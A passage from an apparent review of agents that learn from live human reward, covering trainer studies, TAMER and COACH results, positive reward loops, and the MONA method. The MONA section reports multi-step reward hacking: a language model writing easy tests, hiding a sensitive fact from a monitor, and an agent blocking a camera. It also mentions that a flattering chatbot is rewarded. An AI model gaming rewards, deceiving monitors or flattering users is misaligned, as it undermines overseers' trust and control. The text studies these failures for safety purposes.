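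Trainers also praised more than they punished, with 69.8% of a person's rewards being positive on average. Most trainers already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was doing little right, so the bias wasn't just a response to the robot improving, as Thomaz and colleagues had first suspected. They suggested that people may have felt that the robot needed encouragement, or felt bad about punishing it. They also suggested that people may have given up on punishment because it seemed to do nothing, since a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to a single negative reward.

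Thomaz and colleagues report how many rewards were positive but not how large they were, and the count alone isn't enough to tell whether these trainers were too kind for COACH. If a trainer's feedback equals the advantage, as COACH assumes, it averages 0 over the agent's own choices. Most of the rewards can still be positive. For example, seven rewards of +0.3 and three of −0.7 average 0.

The researchers had expected people to tire and give less feedback as the session went on. Instead, the ratio of rewards to actions, which averaged 0.77 over the whole session, rose through the first three quarters, and for some trainers it passed 1. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though the robot showed no immediate response. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on what people recalled afterwards. The ratio could also have risen without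 any change in the trainers' habits if the robot was doing more things worth praising.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that it could take guidance about its next action as well as feedback on its last one. In a second user study, it learned significantly better on several measures. This supports the claim that people want to guide the robot, because it could hardly benefit from guidance that trainers didn't give, but it doesn't show whether they also want to encourage it. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, the game also led to research on separate channels for different kinds of feedback. Thomaz and Breazeal combined the work in a 2008 journal article, *Teachable robots*.

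### The same step after good and bad behaviour

Sophie's trainers saw different robots do different things, so nobody can tell from their sessions whether a person would have judged the same action differently in another context. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this in the experiment that led to COACH. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to each train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones.

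Participants learned at the start that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog walked the course three times, behaving according to its label on the first two walks and taking the detour on the third. After each step, the participant responded with a slider that ran from −50 (a mild electric shock) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to +50 (treats). The measure was the response to the first step of the third walk, which was the same step for everyone.

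| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean response to the step | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Only the response after bad behaviour was positive. It differed reliably from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. Trainers varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 20 to 25 points. After bad behaviour the mean was well below the median, so some people must have punished the step hard even though it was an improvement.

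The experiment is good evidence that trainers don't give each action a fixed rating, but weaker evidence that their feedback equals the advantage. A dog that always takes the detour gains nothing by taking it again, so the advantage of that step is 0, yet people gave it −18.3. After good behaviour the advantage is negative, so punishment should have been harshest there, but it was slightly milder. A mixed rule fits better, since trainers seem to have judged the step against the route they wanted and punished it less when the dog had behaved worse before.

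### Two hypotheses about the teacher

In the largest of these studies, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared two hypotheses about what kind of learner teachers have in mind. Under the reinforcement hypothesis, teachers assume the learner wants more reward, like Eve hoping for another sticker, so they use rewards as incentives. Under the communication hypothesis, teachers assume the learner works out what they want, so they use rewards as signs.

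A learner of the second kind treats feedback as evidence, as in policy shaping. It keeps a probability for every policy the teacher might be trying to teach and revises it as follows:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here π* is a candidate for the target policy, *h* is everything that has happened so far, and the product measures how well that candidate explains each piece of feedback *f*. Ho and colleagues used a grid of nine tiles, where a learner can follow 2,592 policies.

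The hypotheses make the same prediction when there is only one choice to teach, such as which lever to press, but different predictions when the task takes several steps. On the grid, the dog must go up twice and right twice to reach the house in the far corner while avoiding a garden of four tiles. A teacher who uses reward as a signal should give feedback on every step, while one who uses it as an incentive should praise sparingly along the way to avoid a positive reward loop like Fido's.

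The table applies the two strategies that Ho and colleagues gave to simulated teachers. The values used here are +0.5 for praise, −0.5 for scolding, and 1 for reaching the house. The moves form a loop that follows most of the path and returns to the start through the garden.

| Move | Teacher who sends signs | Teacher who sets incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Up, along the path | +0.5 | 0 |
| Up, along the path | +0.5 | 0 |
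| Right, along the path | +0.5 | 0 |
| Down, into the garden | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Down, through the garden | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden | +0.5 | 0 |
| Total for the loop | +1 | −1 |

A dog that walked straight home would collect 2.5 from the first teacher and 1 from the second. If it did one loop first and counted later rewards in full, it would collect 3.5 from the first teacher and 0 from the second. So only the first teacher's praise contains a positive reward loop. Ho and colleagues could look for such loops in real people's feedback and treat them as evidence against the reinforcement hypothesis.

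### What the teachers did

In the first experiment, 39 online workers each judged 24 single steps, one for every possible move on the grid. They believed that each step came from a different dog, so no dog had a history. Their slider ran from a shock to "a few delicious treats", which Ho and colleagues coded as −1 to +1. The loop in the table earned an average of +1.20. By a stricter test, 36 of the 39 gave feedback with at least one positive loop. For loops through the garden, this test counted only sequences that the participant's own answers implied a dog would prefer to getting nothing. (Asked about two scoldings followed by four praises, 35 said the dog would prefer them to nothing.)

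These people used reward and punishment about equally, and their average response was −0.03, close to the middle of the scale. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are simply reluctant to punish a simulated learner. But the situations differed in ways that could matter, since Ho and colleagues' participants had to respond to every step, the steps covered good and bad moves evenly, and no dog stayed long enough to need encouragement.

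When Ho and colleagues grouped people by their pattern of feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Neither hypothesis had predicted this pattern, which Ho and colleagues call state training. They suggest that these teachers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and meant to add the rest later, or may have expected the dog to recognise types of ground. All but five of the 16 mentioned the house when they described the goal, so most had understood the task.

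One worry about the design is that it mixes incentives, such as a shock or a biscuit, with spoken feedback, such as a scolding or "good dog". Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, giving half only physical options (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and half only verbal ones. The two groups behaved alike, with 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group producing positive loops.

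Teachers might still remove the loops as the dog learns, so a second pair of experiments gave each person one dog over several game days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever the person did, though everyone thought it was at least somewhat responsive. At the end, the researchers made it walk the loop. The shorter version had 37 people and lasted eight days, with two days of perfect performance before the loop. The loop still earned +0.67 on average. Ho and colleagues had published this version in 2015 and reported that 24 of the 37 people gave the loop a positive total. In the longer version, 41 people watched seven perfect days first, and the loop's average fell to +0.19, which was not reliably different from 0.

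Praise for the correct steps faded but did not stop. In the longer version it fell by about 0.05 a day and was still 0.43 on the day of the loop, just below the mark for "good dog". At that rate it would have taken about nine more days to reach 0. Praise equal to the exact advantage would have been 0 once the dog was perfect, so real trainers' feedback changes in the direction that COACH assumes, but slowly.

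People did notice how well the dog was doing. In the shorter version, their daily ratings of its ability correlated 0.95 on average with its true ability, and their ratings of its improvement correlated 0.44 with its true improvement. This supports a premise of COACH, that a trainer can estimate the agent's policy by watching it, but the dog was an easy case because it went from random wandering to a perfect run in a few days.

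In the third set of experiments, learning algorithms controlled the dogs. Ho and colleagues ran it three times with 180 people each. In the third version, the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the white carpet. Each person trained one of six algorithms for ten days. Two of the algorithms interpreted feedback as signs, and four tried to maximise it. Of those four, some learned by trial and error and others planned ahead with a map of the grid.

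All the learners learned to stay on the path. Teachers of the sign readers usually also got them to the house, but teachers of the maximisers often failed because their learners went back for more praise. The maximisers could have learned the task, since all of them reached the house when Ho and colleagues tested them with simulated teachers who set incentives. But people gave the maximisers as much praise as the sign readers for steps along the way. In the first version, they gave the planners slightly more praise than the trial-and-error learners, by about 0.05 on the scale, although the planners were better at exploiting praise.

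### How far the communication hypothesis follows

Together, these experiments with 737 people provide strong evidence that people don't design rewards for a learner that maximises long-term reward. The evidence that people use reward to communicate is weaker. Praising each correct step and scolding each wrong one would also teach the task to a myopic learner. A teacher who thought dogs simply respond to the last treat would therefore behave just like one who thought dogs interpret treats as signals.

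Ho and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking people what dogs would prefer, and most thought a dog would accept two scoldings in exchange for four praises. But someone can believe that a dog would like this trade without believing that a dog in the garden would foresee the praise. Ho and colleagues also note that children and dogs are good at maximising reward, and infer that these learners probably interpret teachers' feedback as communication, since otherwise people would be very bad at teaching them. But people's everyday success at teaching could be explained equally well if the learners are short-sighted.

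The third set of experiments bears on this point, because the teachers could see their learners looping and still didn't cut the praise. Ho and colleagues conclude that people keep using reward and punishment as signs even when this fails. However, the teachers had ten days of at most ten steps each, and might have needed longer to work out what was going wrong. Ho and colleagues also say that the two strategies can mix. If reward and punishment were arbitrary signs, praise could as easily mean "wrong", which seems unlikely, so their use as signs probably depends on one being pleasant and the other not.

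*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) gives more direct evidence for communication, from another setting. It found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as one that hurts. If punishment were only an incentive, removing the harm should make it less effective, whether the learner is short-sighted or far-sighted.

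### What silence means

The slider experiments required a response to every step, so a participant who wanted to do nothing had to choose a neutral answer. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, only 10.5% of responses were at or near the middle of the scale. People apparently had an opinion about nearly every move, at least on a simple grid. Trainers who have two buttons and can press neither may have opinions just as often but not express many of them.

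Loftin and colleagues, in their experiments on training the dog to chase rats, found that trainers differ in when they give no feedback. Some reward correct actions and punish wrong ones. Others reward correct actions but don't respond to mistakes, and others punish mistakes but don't respond to correct actions. Silence therefore indicates a mistake when it comes from the second kind of trainer and a correct action when it comes from the third.

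Suppose one trainer praises 90% of right actions and scolds only 10% of wrong ones, so she is silent after 10% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, there is a 10% chance that it was right when she stays silent. With a second trainer, who scolds 90% of wrong actions and praises only 10% of right ones, that chance is 90%. An agent that knows which trainer it has can learn from silence almost as well as from a button press. In Loftin and colleagues' user studies, their algorithm for estimating the trainer's habit learned faster than methods that treat feedback as a number.

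This suggests a third explanation for the praise in Sophie's Kitchen, besides trainers trying to cheer up the robot or deciding that punishment doesn't work. Trainers who reward success and let mistakes pass would send mostly positive rewards from the first minute. They would express disapproval by staying silent, which a count of rewards doesn't include.

### Keeping trainers engaged

An agent that learns from live reward stops improving when its trainer gets bored. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement While Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether an agent could hold the trainer's interest by showing information about itself. In the study, 51 people trained TAMER agents. One interface showed how well the agent had been performing, and another showed how uncertain it was about its actions, measured by how much feedback it had received on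 similar ones.

Showing trainers either the agent's uncertainty or its performance led them to train longer and give more feedback, but only the performance display produced better agents. Li and colleagues explain this with the maxim that you get what you measure. People who could see the agent's uncertainty tried to reduce it, and feedback in unfamiliar situations can do that even when the feedback is poor. In later work, Li and colleagues showed trainers how their agents ranked against other trainers' agents. This competition also led people to train longer, and it improved the agents' performance.

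The reward an engaged trainer gives therefore depends partly on her goal. A trainer competing for a place in a ranking has a reason to be accurate, because careless praise will lose her points. A trainer who wants to empty an uncertainty meter has much less reason to be accurate. In both cases, the amount of feedback does not show how much she cares about the agent's behaviour for its own sake.

### Encouragement as a motive

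Across these experiments, people adjusted their rewards to the learner. They judged each of the dog's steps against its earlier behaviour, tracked its ability, and praised it less as it became reliable. Sophie's trainers used reward to guide future actions and gave more reward than punishment, though both findings come from one small study with an unusual interface, and the slider experiments did not reproduce the second. The experiments measured behaviour, so the claim that trainers act from social motives, such as a wish to encourage, is an inference.

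Thomaz and colleagues make that inference cautiously. They call encouragement a hypothesis and support it with interviews in which a number of people said they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. That reason concerns teaching rather than kindness, and someone could hold it about any machine that learns. Thomaz and colleagues also observed that trainers adapted to the robot without prompting, but this doesn't require a social motive either, since people adapt to any tool they are trying to understand.

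Better tests of why trainers rarely punished would change their motive and keep the task the same. Thomaz and colleagues planned one such change, in which the robot would respond to a negative reward by undoing its last action. Seeing this response should lead people to punish more if they had held back because punishment seemed to have no effect, but not if they had held back out of kindness. Later versions of the game did interpret positive and negative feedback differently, and the agents learned more efficiently as a result. This confirms that the punishments carried useful information, but it doesn't explain why trainers gave so few.

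The experiments probably understate any social motives trainers have. Ho and colleagues note that their participants knew the dogs and children were virtual, so they had no reason to worry about hurting a learner or to hope it would like them. Most were online workers who earned a dollar or two, and in the experiments that promised a bonus for good training, everyone received it. Ho and colleagues also used the same small grid throughout, and MacGlashan and colleagues' participants saw only three short walks.

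Short sessions especially limit what these experiments can show about how praise fades. Parents and dog owners give feedback for years while doing other things, so their praise may taper much faster than that of people whose only job was to move a slider after every step. Something other than silence may also replace the praise, such as a lasting good opinion that the child or dog can lose. Participants in these experiments didn't know a learner long enough to form such an opinion.

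## Experiments on what agents learn from live reward

Many of the learners in the experiments on trainers followed a script, but agents that learn from live reward can pick up simple skills within minutes, and some outperform their trainers. A typical problem is that agents that look far enough ahead can learn to keep collecting praise without ever doing what the praise was for.

### Skills learned in minutes

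In 2009 Knox and Stone asked nine people to train TAMER agents to play Tetris. The trainers knew nothing about how the agents learned, and at least a quarter of them could not program. Each trainer had two practice runs before the one that counted. By their third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. RRL-KBR, a program that learned from the game's own score, cleared 5 lines at that stage and took 120 games to reach its peak of 50 lines.

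Tetris programs with much more practice did far better than the TAMER agents. A genetic algorithm, which breeds successive generations of players, learned almost nothing in its first 500 games but cleared over 586,000 lines a game after 3,000. The TAMER agents stopped improving early because most trainers had stopped teaching by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. Either the trainers had no more useful feedback to give or the agent's simple model couldn't represent their feedback more accurately.

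The Mountain Car results were closer. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 attempts at the hill. Knox and Stone compared each trainer's second and third agents with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that lost a point for every step it took. They tuned one Sarsa agent to do well over 3 attempts and another to do well over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the first Sarsa agent throughout and beat the second for five attempts, after which it caught up. Agents trained by the five best trainers beat both Sarsa agents, while those trained by the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 attempts.

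Live reward also works on a physical robot, at least with an expert trainer. In 2013 Knox and colleagues taught the wheeled robot Nexi five behaviours by changing only the reward. Nexi could sense where an object was and could turn left or right, go forward or stay still. It learned to go up to the object, to stop about two feet from it, which is about the distance people keep in conversation, and to turn its back on it. In a behaviour called the "toy tantrum", it stayed still while the object was in front of it and otherwise turned from side to side. It also learned to move away from an object behind it, as if repelled by it.

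Teaching Nexi to go up to the object took 27 minutes of active training, and the other four behaviours took between 5 and 10 minutes each. Knox was the only trainer, and by the time he taught those four he had a better strategy and half a day's practice, so training went faster partly because he had improved. Nearly all the unsuccessful sessions failed because the robot's information about its surroundings didn't match what Knox saw. When the object left the range of the cameras that tracked it, Nexi went on acting on its last known position, so Knox's feedback trained it on a situation that no longer existed. The team solved this with an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

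In 2017, Warnell and colleagues gave Deep TAMER a harder test, the Atari game Bowling. The player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it swerve once. Programs that learn from the score do badly at the game, probably because points arrive rarely, and several that trained for days scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270. Nine people each played two games, practised training an agent for ten minutes and then trained one for 15 minutes, typically sending around 1,000 signals.

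On average, the Deep TAMER agents overtook the trainers' own scores after 7 minutes of training and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine trainers trained an agent that played better than they did. Trainers can do this because judging a throw is easier than making one. A trainer may see that the ball swerved too late but be too slow to press the key at the right moment. Double DQN and A3C, two leading algorithms of the time, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes.

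The comparison favors Deep TAMER because the 15 minutes exclude the time Warnell and colleagues spent beforehand training the part of the network that processes images. Bowling is also only one game, and it suits live reward unusually well. A trainer can give feedback as soon as the player aims or swerves, while the score changes only when the ball reaches the pins.

In 2019 Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in a room in Minecraft. One task was to walk to a gold block in the centre, and the other was to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Two of the researchers did the training and needed fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes to teach each task. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block within a few attempts. On patrol, Deep COACH circled the room with occasional lapses, nearly all of which it corrected. Deep TAMER kept stopping, and in some trials it lost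 the behaviour and never recovered it.

The trainers gave less feedback as the Deep COACH agent improved, and almost none towards the end of the patrol task. In the gold-block task, most of their feedback was negative and came early, whereas Sophie's trainers favoured praise. The Deep COACH trainers knew the algorithm, however, and Arumugam and colleagues left tests with novices for later. Their results show that a skilled trainer can teach with very little feedback, but not that ordinary people would.

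### Faces, sliders and comparisons

People press a button deliberately, but they also react to what they see without meaning to teach. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used those reactions as the signal. They recorded people's faces as they watched an agent play a game imperfectly, and trained a neural network to infer from the recordings how good or bad the events in the game were. The network could rank events by their reward, improve an agent's policy using live reactions, and evaluate a robot's movements in a task it had not been trained on.

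Smiles and winces are closer than key presses to the approval people ordinarily get from one another. But facial expressions are reactions to events, and a viewer who winces when an agent crashes may be disappointed by the crash without thinking any worse of the agent. An agent that learns from faces therefore learns to produce events that people like to watch, which overlaps with earning their good opinion but is not always the same.

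In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), trainers deliberately gave continuous feedback, expressing degrees of approval at every moment instead of occasionally pressing a key. GUIDE turns this feedback into frequent rewards and trains a model to imitate it and take over when the trainer stops. In a study with 50 people, ten minutes of feedback raised success rates by up to 30% compared with a standard reinforcement learning agent. The agents also used the tasks' own sparse rewards, so the result shows that live feedback speeds up learning but not that it can replace every other reward.

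A follow-up, *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), converts live reward into preferences, because the scores that trainers gave in real time were noisy and inconsistent. It compares pieces of behaviour that occurred close together in time, treats the one with the higher feedback as preferred, discards pairs with nearly equal feedback, and fits a reward model to the rest. Agents that continued training against this model did better than agents that used the raw scores. Agents trained on a version that pooled many trainers' judgements did better even than agents trained on rewards designed by experts.

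Converting scores to preferences helps because a trainer's standards can drift, as they did with the fading praise that caused trouble for TAMER. If a trainer becomes stricter over ten minutes, a score of 0.5 at the end means something different from a score of 0.5 at the start. Two scores given a few seconds apart still reflect roughly the same standard, so their order still holds. As in all preference training, though, the conversion loses the zero point that separates approval from disapproval.

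### Two steps from the goal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) reexamined data from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. In total, 45 of them gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone noted that this habit is harmless to a myopic agent but could be disastrous for one that adds up future reward.

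Suppose a trainer stands at the end of a corridor and teaches an agent to come to her. She gives +1 for each step towards her and 0 for each step back, and the session ends when the agent arrives. From two steps away, going straight to her earns 1 + γ. The agent could also step forward, step back and repeat this for ever, which earns

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The loop is worth more than arriving when γ² + γ > 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.618. The trainer might try to prevent this by punishing each step back or by adding a bonus for arrival. The table gives the smallest punishment or bonus that, used alone, would make arriving at least as good as the loop.

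| Discount factor γ | Going straight | Looping | Punishment needed per step back | Bonus needed on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | none | none |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.96 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.26 | 0.71 | 3.74 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 50.25 | 0.97 | 48.75 |

The punishment needed is γ² + γ − 1, which approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, so a far-sighted agent will give up the loop only if each step back is punished about as much as a step forward is rewarded. The bonus needed is γ/(1 − γ²) − 1, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1 the loop's total reward is infinite, so no finite bonus can outweigh it.

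A trainer could avoid this trap in the corridor by scolding every step back as firmly as she praised every step forward. But she would have to do this every time, and it might not be enough elsewhere. Fido's detour had four praised steps and only two scolded ones, so he still gained reward overall when praise and scolding were equal in size. Arumugam and colleagues describe a similar trap in their patrol task. If a trainer praised the agent at each corner and punished it for crossing the middle of the room, an agent that maximised its total reward would stay at one corner and collect the praise there.

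### Agents that circled

Knox and Stone tested the idea on the 19 models of human reward that people had produced by training Mountain Car agents in 2009. They used the models' predictions as the reward for new agents, with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent made 4,000 attempts to climb the hill, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

With the discount factor γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and 18 did with γ at 0.99. The agents at γ = 1 performed well at first and then collapsed. Knox and Stone watched agents from five of the models, and every one was going round in a circuit. The agents did learn, but as the discount factor rose, they collected more of the predicted praise and did worse at the task.

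The trainers had taught myopic agents, though, and might have given different feedback to agents that looked ahead. So in a second experiment, online workers trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested. Each agent was a simulated robot learning to cross a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The robot used TAMER to model the trainer's reward, then planned with that model by recalculating the value of every cell about 40 times per step. Its plans were therefore close to optimal for the reward its current model predicted, so poor planning could not explain any failure.

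Knox and Stone kept data from 42 trainers, each of whom worked with one of five discount factors (γ). A session lasted until the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006), and the evidence for a difference between 0 and 0.9 was weaker (p = 0.03). With only 7 to 10 trainers per group, the experiment could not show whether success differed between 0 and 0.7.

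Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained a positive reward loop, so most trainers would have failed with a fully far-sighted agent. Even among trainers who gave more punishment than praise, half created such a loop. At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any robot that did. A parent or teacher would expect the reverse, since praise normally goes to pupils who are doing well.

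Trainers adapted to their robots. Everyone who taught a myopic robot gave more praise than punishment, but most who taught robots with a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that the reward key brought little response and that "only" the punishment key worked. The balance of praise and punishment therefore depends partly on the learner, and the robot may partly explain the praise in Sophie's Kitchen, where the discount factor was 0.75. Adapting was still not enough for most people who taught the most far-sighted robots.

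### When the goal leads back to the start

In these tasks, looping earns more reward than reaching the goal because the praise stops on arrival. In their 2015 article, Knox and Stone removed that penalty by making the task continuing. When the robot reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, and it counted the reward from later trips as a result of arriving. In the corridor, such an agent earns +1 on every step if it keeps walking to the trainer. With γ at 0.9, that is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, compared with 5.26 for stepping back and forth.

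They repeated the maze experiment with this one change and 20 to 23 people in each group. Performance was now similar at every discount factor below 1, and full success was most common at 0.99. Performance was lower at γ = 1, which is unsurprising because total rewards over an endless task are then infinite and hard to compare. Trainers whose robots succeeded no longer had to be unusually harsh. Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first case of an agent learning successfully from human reward while looking far ahead.

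Unlike the myopic robots, those with γ at 0.99 seem to have learned where the trainer wanted them to go, as well as which way to turn in each cell. Knox and Stone took the robots that had reached the goal five times and started them from ten cells off the best route. Of these, 19 had γ at 0.99, and 18 of the 19 found the goal from all ten cells. When Knox and Stone then blocked the best route just before the goal, 9 of the 19 found a way round, compared with one robot with γ at 0.9, one with γ at 1, and none with γ below 0.9. The robots with γ at 0.99 may also have explored more of the maze during training, which Knox and Stone acknowledge could explain some of their success away from the best route.

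The remedy depends on planning over the whole maze, which is possible with 30 cells but impossible in most real tasks. Knox and Stone therefore tested a planner that, like most practical ones, concentrates on places near the agent. With γ at 0.99, its robots took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, against 70 for robots that planned over every cell. The likely cause is again too much praise. Every cell started with a value of 0, and praise raised the values of cells near the robot, so the robot stayed in familiar places instead of exploring. While it stayed there, the trainer had no chance to praise it near the goal.

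A continuing task also fails if the trainer praises unevenly. In a ten-step corridor where only one awkward step, through a narrow door, earns +1, an agent that repeatedly walks the whole corridor collects +1 every ten steps, while an agent that steps back and forth through the door collects +1 every two. A trainer who saves her praise for difficult moments, as many good teachers do, would create this pattern.

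### Rewards that cannot add up

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had already worked out which extra rewards a designer can safely add to a task. They discuss a simulated bicycle that earned reward for progress towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away, and so learned to ride in small circles near the start. Their method gives every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising it is, and sets the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ at

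$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential in the corridor is the negative of the number of steps left to the trainer, and γ is 0.9. Stepping forward from two steps away then earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and stepping back earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. Going forward and back forever has a discounted return of (1.1 − 0.72)/0.19 = 2. Going straight to the trainer has a return of 1.1 + 0.9 × 1, also 2.

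Looping no longer earns more than other routes, but any way of spending time in the corridor now earns the same total, so these rewards alone give a far-sighted agent no reason to reach the goal. Ng and colleagues intended them as an addition to a task that has its own reward, where they help the agent find that reward sooner without changing which policy is best. An agent that learns only from a trainer has no other reward. The trainer would have to add a reward for reaching the goal and calculate the rest of her feedback from the agent's discount factor, which trainers don't do while watching a robot.

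Knox and Stone considered a cruder fix, making every reward negative so that the agent hurries to finish. They rejected it because it would make the agent seek any ending, including a bad one. A robot that could end its session by falling down the stairs would learn to do so, and the trainer could no longer teach it which endings she wants.

COACH doesn't need special rewards because it interprets ordinary feedback as an advantage. With true advantages, an agent can't gain net reward by going in circles. In the corridor, suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. The state one step from the goal then has a value of 1, and the state two steps away has a value of 0.9. For an agent that always goes straight to the goal, a step forward is no better than usual, so its advantage is 0. A step back from one step away has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. A trainer who gave exact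 advantages would therefore give no feedback on correct steps and mild criticism for wrong ones.

Ho and colleagues' participants were still praising correct steps after a week of perfect behaviour, so real feedback isn't an exact advantage. COACH still escapes the loop if each signal affects only the action it follows. Praise makes the step forward more likely, silence doesn't change how likely the step back is, and the agent never compares the two sums in the table. This protection weakens as the eligibility trace gets longer, because a step back then gets some credit for the praise that follows it. In Deep COACH, the credit is multiplied by 0.35 for each step into the past and stops at the previous piece of feedback, so a step back can get only about a third of the praise for the next step forward. However, the agent learns what to do in the situations it has been in, without learning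 what the trainer wants overall.

An agent that reads feedback as a message has no reward total to inflate either, and agents of this kind usually reached the house in Ho and colleagues' experiments. But such an agent may misread the trainer. If it learned from one of the many teachers who praised any step onto the path, it could conclude that walking up and down the path was the whole task. It might then behave just like an agent in a reward loop, but because of a mistaken belief about what the trainer wanted.

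The simplest remedy is myopia, which is built into TAMER. With γ at 0, the agent compares only immediate rewards, so it prefers the step forward in the corridor, which earns 1, to the step back, which earns 0. But in the blocked maze, none of the myopic robots found another way to the goal. Myopia also removes only the loops that come from adding up future reward. Arumugam and colleagues saw their Deep TAMER agent get stuck alternating between left and right turns. The time windows for successive signals overlapped, so each turn received some credit for feedback on the other, and the agent looped without planning to collect more reward.

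### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

TAMER's justification for myopia is that the trainer has already considered the consequences of each action, so the agent doesn't have to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a similar division of labour as a safety measure for more capable agents, including ones based on language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit an action with the whole discounted sum of rewards that follows it. MONA credits the action at step *t* only with its immediate reward *r* plus an overseer's approval *q*, which reflects how useful she expects the action to be later:

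$$r_t + q_t$$

Later rewards drop out of the sum, so the agent gains nothing from an action that only sets up a larger reward. In the corridor, where the trainer's feedback serves as *q*, this is TAMER's rule. The step back is the simplest example of the behaviour MONA is meant to prevent, a move whose only value is the later reward it makes possible.

Farquhar and colleagues call such behaviour multi-step reward hacking, and they tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then the software itself, and its reward depended on whether the software passed. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. With MONA it gained nothing from easy tests, because its reward for writing tests depended on whether the overseer thought they were good.

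In another two-step setting, a language model reviewed loan applications. The reward favoured decisions that depended on a sensitive fact about the applicant, and a monitor penalised the model for reasoning about that fact openly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in its first piece of writing and use it in the second. The third setting was a grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one, and the session ended once a camera detected a box going in. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera's view and push in more boxes. In each setting MONA prevented the hack, even though the overseer could not detect it.

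These demonstrations were small, and their overseers were programs, not people. Each setting also made it fairly easy to judge an early step. A reader can tell whether a software test is thorough without seeing the software, but may not know whether an unusual move in a long project will help. An overseer who approves only of moves she understands will train an agent to make only those moves. Knox and Stone found this limit in TAMER when a trainer doesn't know about a good action.

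The timing of approval matters too. A TAMER trainer responds a second or so after the action, when she may already have seen its results. An overseer in MONA has to judge an action by what she expects it to lead to. If she waited and approved of whatever had gone well, the agent would again be rewarded for arranging outcomes that look good, and MONA's safeguard would be lost.

MONA doesn't help even a careful overseer when the agent can win undeserved approval in a single step. A chatbot that flatters its user gets the reward for that same answer, so shortening its horizon doesn't reduce the incentive to flatter.

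## Observations of systems rewarded by their own users

Most of these experiments used recruited participants, and most sessions were short. Some systems instead get their reward from people who use them for their own purposes and react when they feel like it. These cases show what people praise when nobody has asked them to teach, and sometimes what harm follows. But developers usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which signal caused which behaviour.

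### Cobot

LambdaMOO, founded in 1990, is a text-based virtual world where people type to talk, walk between rooms and perform actions such as comforting a friend. A software agent called Cobot joined in September 1999 and spent most of its time in the Living Room, answering questions and reporting who talked to whom. On 10 May 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let Cobot start acting unprompted and learning from people's reactions, and they describe what happened in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000). *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls Cobot the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment.

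Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic from sport or politics in one of four ways, remark on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. It could also start a "roll call" in one of two ways. A roll call was a local word game in which someone announced a sentiment, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who agreed joined in.

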